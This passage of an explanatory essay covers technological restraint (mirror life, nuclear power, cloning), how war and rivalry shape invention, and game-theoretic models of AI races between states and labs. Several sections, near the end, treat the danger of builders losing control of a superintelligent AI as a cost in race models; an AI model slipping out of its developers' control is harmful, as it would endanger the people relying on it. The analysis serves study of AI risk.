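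Even so, Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-unanimity among experts suggests. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. Hardly anyone wants to ban individual mirror molecules, which could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the same research would help to build a mirror cell. At a debate covered in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva science foundation, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules. Restraint has required little sacrifice so far, since Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the possible creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away, but it will require much more if somebody gets close.

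### What other cases suggest

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases like these. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes many of them, including nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He has a longlist of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper investigation.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the small research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test, under which someone must have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The group has studied nuclear power, human challenge trials (which test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers) and geoengineering, such as cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

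| Technology | Who held back, and when | What they gave up | Why restraint held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | The US Congress stopped funding one in 1971, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. President Trump ordered the repeal of the ban in 2025. | Much faster long flights | Noise and high fuel costs. Britain and France flew Concorde until 2003 but never recovered the cost of developing it. |
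| Nuclear power | Italy, after referendums in 1987 and 2011; Germany, which closed its last plants in 2023 | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year across the countries that held back, as AI Impacts estimates | Accidents helped turn local protests into national movements, and other fuels were available. France kept its plants. |
| Human cloning and germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) | Scientists and many governments, on cloning since the late 1990s | Possible treatments for infertility and inherited disease | Moral objections and poor safety in animals. He Jiankui broke the norm on editing in 2018, and a Chinese court jailed him. |
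| Blinding lasers | Parties to a 1995 protocol, including the United States and China | A weapon that companies in both countries had already developed | Armies lost little, and the protocol still allows lasers that blind people incidentally. |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | The shoguns, from the 1600s to the 1850s | Improvements in guns | Long peace and few foreign threats. Maas lists a 250-year ban, but historians doubt that there was one. The shoguns restricted gunmaking, and farmers kept many guns to protect crops. |
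| Mirror-image bacteria | Scientists, since December 2024 | A research goal and perhaps some cheaper drugs | Holding so far. Nobody had made one by November 2026, as Glickstein confirms. |

Maas finds that states have more easily dropped technologies that took many years of work to produce benefits and had no profitable uses along the way. Projects were also easier to drop when a single institution controlled them or the public disliked them. He concedes that AI mostly lacks these features. Many companies compete to build it, and they sell each version while they develop the next. AI also lacks many of the features that have allowed states to ban weapons together. But while scientific failure stopped some of the projects he lists, treaties, public pressure and disputes between government departments stopped others, so lawyers and campaigners have several ways to intervene.

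AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts more weight on social norms, especially when regulators can enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would lose its standing with doctors and might not survive. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them when something they approve goes wrong but rarely when they block something useful. Scientists have the most influence at an early stage. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo for decades. After the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

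Stopping people from using a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and protest reduced construction, which gave the industry fewer chances to learn. AI Impacts is unsure how much this approach would slow AI, since a company could develop a dangerous system without selling it widely. It also worries that partial success may not be enough for AI. The risk from nuclear plants is roughly proportional to their number, so a norm that stops most of them prevents most of the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a norm that stops nine developers out of ten might fail completely.

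### Whether restraint survives a large prize

A skeptic could argue that in all these cases people gave up things they didn't much want. Barnett and colleagues argue this about nuclear power and cloning, and it fits the other cases fairly well. Germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and CFCs had substitutes. Geoengineering is a harder case. AI Impacts values it at $1–10 trillion a year and puts its cost at only $1–10 billion, but the benefits of a cooler planet would go to everybody, so no single country could collect more than a share. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its cases. Vaccine trials are similar, since Pfizer would not have earned the full value of the lives a faster vaccine would have saved.

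Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the skeptic. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden could have built a bomb in the 1960s and chose not to. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their attempts under American pressure, although both faced dangerous neighbors. A bomb would have been extremely valuable to all three countries. But South Korea had an American alliance and Taiwan relied on American support, which gave them a partial substitute for a bomb. None of the three was a great power. All five permanent members of the Security Council built the bomb, as India did later, and none of them has given it up.

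Great powers have accepted limits, however. From 1972 to 2002 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) kept a treaty that restricted defenses against long-range missiles, although each side would have liked a shield that worked. They could check on each other by satellite, without admitting inspectors. Neither side knew how to build a reliable shield at the time, which made the treaty easier to keep. Still, it lasted thirty years, and many people who want to slow down AI would like a delay that long.

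The skeptic also has to answer Drago's complaint that anyone can call a prize small after somebody has declined it. In the early 1970s, American officials judged germ weapons nearly useless while Soviet officials hired thousands of people to build them, so the size of the prize was partly a matter of opinion. The skeptic is probably right that a great power won't permanently give up a technology it thinks it needs to survive. But the cases are much less discouraging about delays, partial limits, and technologies whose military value officials still dispute.

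### The technologies nobody remembers

Maas argues that historians undercount cases of restraint. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan, never carried out, for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A government that quietly abandons a project may leave no public record, and if a record does exist, later readers tend to assume that the project would never have worked.

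Lists of abandoned technologies can exaggerate how much restraint there was, because some of those technologies lost to better alternatives. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the belief that gasoline cars were more masculine. Weak batteries explain the decline at least as well, and if they were the cause, the case is not evidence of restraint.

Violations also leave few traces. In 1988 a researcher could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because Pasechnik had not yet defected and exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program. Governments may also be secretly violating some agreements that appear to be holding today. AI Impacts calls the Soviet program its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

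These errors can offset each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose historians know of 50 attempts at restraint, of which 20 held, a success rate of 40%. If another 30 held and left no record, the true rate is 50 out of 80, or about 63%. But if half of those 50 successes involved technologies that would never have worked anyway, only 25 genuine successes remain against 30 failures, and the rate drops to 45%. If five of those 25 were secretly violated and so count as failures, the rate is 36%, below the original 40%.

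The missing cases are a good reason to distrust any overall success rate, including a pessimistic one. They matter less for rivalry between great powers, where attempts at restraint are few and the important ones are well known. Unlike hovertrains and electric cars, the Baruch Plan and the missile defense treaty bear on whether Washington and Beijing could hold back together. Both depended heavily on whether each side could watch the other without exposing itself to attack.

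## How war and rivalry change the speed and direction of invention

Attempts to restrain technology often fail, and governments that expect a war pay for inventions they would have ignored in peacetime. Some of those inventions arrive years early. But war also kills researchers, closes borders and takes laboratories away from civilian work, so its effect on the overall speed of invention is much less certain than its effect on what people invent.

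Rivalry affects invention through money, urgency, secrecy and tolerance of risk. Governments fund research whose cost no company could expect to recover. Urgency makes them try several methods at once and build before they finish testing. Secrecy keeps results from the enemy, but also from colleagues who could have used them or spotted a mistake. People who think waiting could lose them the war accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Money and urgency mostly speed research up, while secrecy usually slows it down. Tolerance of risk speeds it up too, but makes disaster more likely.

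### The Manhattan Project

In 1939 refugee physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the US government's first grant for the research was $6,000. Progress was slow until the army took over in 1942 and began spending the two billion dollars that the bomb eventually cost.

Nobody knew which way of making the explosive would work, so the project's director, General Leslie Groves, paid for several at once. Builders started on a huge uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, before engineers had a working version of the filters it depended on. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three methods takes two years to try, costs the same, and has an even chance of working. Trying all three at once gives an 87.5% chance of success within two years. Trying them one at a time gives the same chance but could take six years, though it costs about 40% less on average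 because the work stops at the first success.

Secrecy created its own dangers. According to Richard Feynman, workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium solution in unsafe quantities because nobody had told them what it was, and the officers in charge did not know that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. Scientists at Los Alamos, where Feynman worked, had to insist on explaining the danger to them.

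The greatest risk came up at a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942. Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more heat and ignite the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Such a fire can spread only if the reactions produce heat faster than the hot gas loses it, mostly as radiation. Hans Bethe soon found faults in Teller's assumptions and concluded that the fire would die out. Robert Oppenheimer still travelled to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who was overseeing the research. Compton said in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, though Bethe denied that there had been any such chance. The best-known written calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that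 heat losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but they thought more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

The physicists did check, and they were right. But a few people inside a secret project decided how much risk the rest of the world would bear, and nobody outside could examine their work. Experts of the same caliber made a serious mistake in 1954, when they assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so.

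The project also continued after its original reason was gone. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos the next month because he had joined only to stop Hitler from getting a bomb first. Hardly anyone followed him. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never tried harder to speed up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. This was partly inertia, since the program by then had a budget, a staff and new purposes. But the war with Japan also continued, and officials had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943.

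### What the money left behind

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies how wartime research funding affected later invention. Gross and Sampat collected all 2,254 contracts that the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) made with companies and universities from 1940 to 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

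They grouped patents by county and technology so they could compare electronics in one county with electronics in another, or with chemicals in the same county. For each group they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. Before 1940, patenting had grown at the same rate in groups with high and low shares. In the heavily funded groups it rose sharply during the war, fell when the contracts ended, and then grew rapidly in the 1950s. A doubling of OSRD's share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and then returned to their old level, but by 1965 they were at more than ten times their prewar level.

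The later growth came from other companies and inventors that moved in or started up where research was already concentrated, not from the wartime inventors and their firms. This is good evidence that a few years of military research can change what people invent, and where, for decades. It is weaker evidence that such research increases the total amount of invention, since an engineer who moves to Boston stops inventing somewhere else, and Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their comparison captures widening gaps between places. They also found that American patenting in the funded technologies grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, which suggests a national gain, though part of the difference may reflect the war's damage to America's competitors.

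OSRD chose projects for their usefulness in the war it was fighting. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which it regarded as weapons for some later war. The patent class that includes radar accounted for 0.2% of American patents in the late 1930s and 6.6% of OSRD's.

The space race shows what rivalry can do without a war. NASA received more than 0.7% of America's national income in the mid-1960s, but it hired firms that already had useful skills, so their later success could have had causes other than NASA's spending. To address this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the skills a space program needed. They then searched older American patents for the counties and industries that had those skills before 1958, and followed manufacturing there until 1992.

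NASA's contractors grew by 35–50%, but neighboring counties and other local industries gained almost nothing. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports that each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. An early draft, Kantor and Whalley (2023), put the figure at $1.60, so the exact number is unreliable. Both versions conclude that the moon program did no more for the economy than ordinary government spending. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said the program combined existing ideas and sped up their development without necessarily adding to knowledge.

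The two studies can both be right, because one measures patents and the other measures factory output. OSRD also paid for young fields such as microwave electronics, which turned out to have many civilian uses, while NASA paid for the engineering for one mission.

### Whether the inventions needed a military customer

The economist Vernon Ruttan made a much broader claim for military demand in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). He traced six general-purpose technologies, which many industries use, to American defense spending: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites. In 1953 the Army Signal Corps paid for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and as late as 1960 military buyers accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales. These orders gave manufacturers the practice they needed to make chips cheap. Boeing doubted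 that early airline sales would cover the cost of developing a jet airliner, but solved the problem by winning an Air Force contract for a refueling plane.

Ruttan concluded that all six industries would have developed much later without military support, because private investors rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return. Most of his cases depend on Cold War spending, so they are evidence more about long rivalry than about fighting. He also thought military buying was unlikely to produce such technologies again without a major war, since the defense industry had become a much smaller part of the economy.

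Jurgen Brauer's *Review article* (2007) objects that Ruttan describes what happened without seriously asking what would have happened otherwise. Germany's Konrad Zuse and the Americans John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had working digital computers by 1941, and scientists would have wanted to connect their computers whether or not the Pentagon paid. The military may even have held civilian technology back by hiring away researchers and keeping results secret. Brauer's own alternative history is sometimes weak. He suggests that passengers might be flying in airships today if wartime air defenses had not exposed the airships' weaknesses, but jets are several times faster.

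The history of the transistor suggests that war can both slow and speed up invention. William Shockley and Walter Brattain of Bell Laboratories tried to make a semiconductor amplifier around 1940, failed, and then left for war work. Meanwhile, radar research produced much purer germanium and silicon. Brattain and John Bardeen used germanium to build the first working transistor in December 1947. Nobody knows whether the interruption or the better materials had the larger effect.

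### What war takes away

Henry Moseley, who showed what the atomic number of an element means physically, died at Gallipoli in 1915 aged 27. Germany drove out many of its scientists before the Second World War. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed about 15% of the physicists at German universities, mostly because they were Jewish. The economist Fabian Waldinger found in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) that departments that lost scientists produced less for decades, while those that lost buildings to Allied bombs recovered fairly quickly. Nazi ideology caused the dismissals, so these losses cannot all be attributed to war. Some of the expertise Germany lost moved abroad, and several of the refugees helped build the American atomic bomb.

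The First World War also split science into hostile camps. Allied scientists boycotted German colleagues for years after the fighting stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) compared scientists who had relied on the latest research from abroad with those who had relied on research from their own country. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less of the research that earned Nobel nominations. Fewer of their new ideas later appeared in patents.

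During the Second World War, the US Patent Office imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 applications. Daniel Gross found that firms moved away from the affected fields and that other inventors were slower to build on the hidden inventions. Commercial television began in the United States in July 1941, but in 1942 the government stopped companies from making sets until the war was nearly over. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that American manufacturing became less productive during the war because factories had to switch to unfamiliar products while short of materials. Wartime disruption to trade can also prompt invention. After Japan captured the plantations that grew most of America's rubber, American companies built a synthetic rubber industry in about two years.

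War seems best at speeding up the last steps from known science to a working product, if the product can help within a few years. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but mass production began only during the war. In *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer judge that most military innovations of the Second World War improved or extended existing weapons, with exceptions such as radar, nuclear weapons, missiles and early computers. Basic science that depends on foreign colleagues tends to suffer, as do products with only civilian customers.

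The mix of inventions therefore shifts towards weapons and other things armies need. Some of these protect people, as penicillin and malaria drugs did. But wartime governments fund protection when it helps them win, which is a poor substitute for differential technological development. They face no comparable pressure to fund safeguards whose main benefit would come after the war or go equally to the enemy.

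### Races against rivals who were not running

In June 1942, the month when the US Army set up the Manhattan District, Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, on atomic energy. Speer came away believing that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany continued with a small reactor program. The Americans and British were therefore racing a rival that had largely stopped trying to build a bomb. Their fear was reasonable in 1942, because German chemists had discovered fission and Germany had uranium and some of the world's best physicists. It was harder to defend by early 1944, when British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work, but Groves wanted more certainty before he accepted this.

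The missile gap was a bigger mistake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence officials estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. President Eisenhower was much less alarmed, as Ruttan notes, because American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union for more than a year. But the flights were secret, so he could not easily use their findings to reassure the public. Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting about missiles he did not have.

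In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, the official estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers had dropped to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of the supposed missile gap. The false alarm thus contributed to a real arms race, as the Soviet Union expanded its own force and overtook the American one in numbers around 1970.

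Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, warn that mistaken fears like these led the United States to rush into military technologies it did not necessarily need. They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a buildup that does not suit a state's actual security situation. Similar doubts led Cold War analysts to question the action-reaction theory, which held that each side was reacting to the other. War on the Rocks describes three studies of this question, two of them highly classified, prompted by concern that the theory had produced bad American policy.

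Governments also underestimate rivals. Many American officials expected the Soviet atomic bomb to come years later than it did in 1949, and Western governments missed the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Belfield and Ruhl themselves call for vigilance towards China and Russia in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their warning is therefore a reason to pay to find out what a rival is doing before spending much more on getting ahead of it. The Corona spy satellites, for example, cost far less than the missiles.

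### How far AI fits the pattern

The American government was almost the only customer for atomic bombs, but private companies lead in AI and can sell it to anyone. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, while technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly for drones and other vehicles rather than the most capable general models. China's government has taken a more direct role as an investor. In March 2025 it announced a venture fund that it hoped would attract about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) over twenty years for AI and other advanced technologies.

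More government money would probably speed up AI by a smaller proportion than it sped up nuclear fission, because investors already fund AI heavily and competition between companies already makes the work urgent. A government could still provide things that companies are slow to get even with plenty of money, such as electricity and building permits. It could also make rival companies pool their chips and researchers, which might put one project far ahead without increasing total spending. In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI and government data for scientific research, and compared it to the Manhattan Project.

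Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why a government might hesitate to take over AI companies. The companies have the expertise, and tight control makes them less effective. But companies left alone may neglect work that the military wants, or let the technology reach a rival. Officials therefore have reason to leave companies alone when the technology is changing rapidly, but also to control them when geopolitical rivalry is strong. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect officials to impose strict rules backed by monitoring and penalties, and to keep changing the system because no arrangement provides both full control and full competence. If they are right, a wartime takeover could slow AI development, at least for a while.

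Governments want access to AI for themselves and not for their rivals. American export controls on AI chips are meant to deny rivals that access. In 2026 a dispute over the US government's own access became public. In January Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, issued an AI strategy in which he judged moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that don't quite do what people intend. He also wanted contracts to allow any lawful military use. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business. At the end of February he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, and the company went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

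A state can thus put heavy pressure on AI companies without funding or owning them, and Hegseth did so without a great-power war. His strategy is also an example of a state accepting more risk as rivalry grows. Anthropic's refusal, however, shows that a company with other customers can resist in a way that Groves's contractors hardly could. AI companies can also still stop work on their own, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September 2026. It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act would let a president order a company to resume training or remove safeguards. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, so even a wartime president might not win in court.

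## Why rivals may give up safety for speed

Two rival governments can both end up running reckless projects even if each wants to be careful. Each has to decide without being sure what the other will do, and being careful puts a government at a greater disadvantage if its rival isn't. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, helps explain when rivals end up in this situation and when they can avoid it.

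### A game with two states

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally capable states are building a dangerous technology, and each can go slowly or race. The probability of a disaster that ruins both is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one races, and 40% if both race. If there is no disaster, a lone racer always wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 and disaster is worth 0. Each state's expected payoff then depends on how much losing to the other is worth.

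| | If losing is worth 0 | If losing is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 45 each | 72 each |
| One races | 70 for the racer, 0 for the other | 70 for the racer, 42 for the other |
| Both race | 30 each | 48 each |

If losing is worth 0, each state does better by racing, whether the other goes slowly (70 rather than 45) or races (30 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 30, although both could have had 45 by going slowly, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to go slowly is useless here without enforcement, because each state gains by breaking it.

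If losing is worth 60, a state that breaks the promise gets 70 instead of 72, so it has no reason to break it. But it is also stable for both states to race, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 48 by racing and only 42 by going slowly. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a state should go slowly only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. If losing is worth 70, it needs to be only about 24% sure.

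The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when losing is worth about 56, and above 75 a state does better by going slowly even against a rival that races. A worse disaster can also make mutual slowness stable, as happens when losing is worth 0 and disaster is worth less than −125. The same technology can therefore produce different games, depending on how bad each government considers defeat and disaster.

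### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race, and most later models start from it. Several teams compete, and each has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.3 beats a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.8, and then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

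A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the two-state game, a payoff of 0 for losing meant an enmity of 1, and a payoff of 60 meant an enmity of 0.4.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, which they thought was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made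 its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The formulas for the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues consider give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

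| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With µ (the importance of skill) at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

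The most surprising result is that knowing more can increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is possible only when every team is weak. If all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very strong team cuts corners on safety when another is close behind, and close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. In some cases, though, knowing more lowers the risk. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, two teams run a 67% risk if they know each other's capabilities and a 78% risk if each knows only its own.

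These percentages follow from simplified assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster, that every bit of caution slows a team down, and that only the winner can do any harm. In practice, some safety work also improves the product, for example by making an AI system more reliable. The model is more useful for showing which conditions make a race more dangerous than for estimating the danger of any actual race.

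### Luck and secrecy

In that model the highest score always wins, which seems unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a model in which a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins about 52% of the time. At 50, a state with the same lead wins more than 99% of the time.

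Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners gains little if luck settles the result. Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. In an example with high enmity (0.9), openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time, and more dangerous above it.

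Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this theory to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 that a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists began to hide their work and the government spent far more. This fits the theory, but governments generally spend more on a project as it becomes more promising, whether or not they have a rival. The missile gap better illustrates the danger of secrecy, since the United States might have built fewer missiles if the Soviet Union had credibly shown how few it had.

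Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because its rival's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway. If the two states' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its capability, they choose about 45% less safety than when only the winner's precautions matter. This version is probably more realistic for AI, since companies test and release many systems before anyone wins the race.

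### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk. In their model, two states gradually learn how a technology works. At any time, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The first state to succeed wins, and a disaster harms both.

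In one example, with enmity at 0.3, whether the states hold back depends on the risk of disaster each time one of them deploys its most powerful version of the technology. Above about 20%, both can hold off while one is behind, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version. Research that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes each use safer but a disaster more likely overall, because the states stop holding back. This is called risk compensation, as when drivers brake later because they have better brakes.

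Once the risk is below 17%, further safety improvements only help. Safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will deploy their most powerful versions anyway. So the result is a poor argument against safety research in general, but a reason to worry about improvements that make a system seem just safe enough to use. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until they have reduced the risk substantially.

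*Safety Not Guaranteed* also concludes that the state that is behind may be the more dangerous one. It tends to give up if it has little chance of winning. But if it is fairly capable and dreads losing, it will gamble on a technology it barely understands. Catching up may make it more cautious, because it can then get the same performance more safely. Armstrong and colleagues instead found the greatest danger when the top two teams are close together. The results differ partly because states in the newer model can wait and learn, which gives a state that has caught up a good alternative to gambling.

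*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the unsafe choice earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Unsafe players also risk losing everything. Without that risk, two players who always choose unsafe would expect 68 points in total, against 59 for two who always play safe. Once the risk exceeds about 13%, both are better off playing safe, but the unsafe choice is still tempting in each round.

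One remedy is for the leader to give the laggard a reason not to gamble. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. If the rewards for being ahead are high, whether this works depends on how far behind the laggard is.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Many people who want the United States to race believe the country is already in a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formal version of this view. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability growth, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both states do as little safety work as they can. But the formula has no term for disaster. Any game in which states care only about relative power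 will end in a race, so the important question is whether governments care so little about disaster.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one state's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. The second point matters most in an assurance game, where announcing a race can destroy the trust that would have made it unnecessary.

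In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

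Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. First, a rival that foresees defeat has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Scholars study this problem in more detail with bargaining models of war. Second, a system that could defeat a nuclear power would also be a mortal threat to its builders if they lost control of it, and the race would have pushed them to build it quickly. Third, whoever controlled the system could use it at home, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect. A state would have to survive all three dangers to benefit from winning. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

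This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions and thinks that winning would make a state safe. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it is weaker against someone who expects AI to strengthen armies and economies gradually. They also move quickly from the dangers of racing to the claim that states face an assurance game. A leader who sees a good chance of winning safely might still prefer to race alone. Losing democracy would be terrible for citizens, but a president or general who expected to control the system might not see it as a loss.

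In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster must be before restraint is in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, while pausing carries no risk. The other variables are the size of the leader's lead, how much better it is to win than to lose, how much luck matters, and the harm from losing control of the AI, which they allow to be far greater than the value of winning.

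When two states are equally matched, the winner takes everything and luck matters little, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. A mutual pause is still stable if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A state will pause while its rival races only if that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between the two thresholds the states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Below 1.6, both race. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

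Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction would probably put the cost well above 1.6. But the model favors a pause by assuming that it removes all the risk. It also assumes that if both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence and wins the prize safely. Roussel and colleagues present their results as a case for a moratorium, but this second assumption means the results better support a slower, more careful race than a ban. The researchers also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and safety summits. These show that concern has spread, but they are weak evidence of how a president would weigh catastrophe against defeat by China.

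### Rivals who can watch and respond

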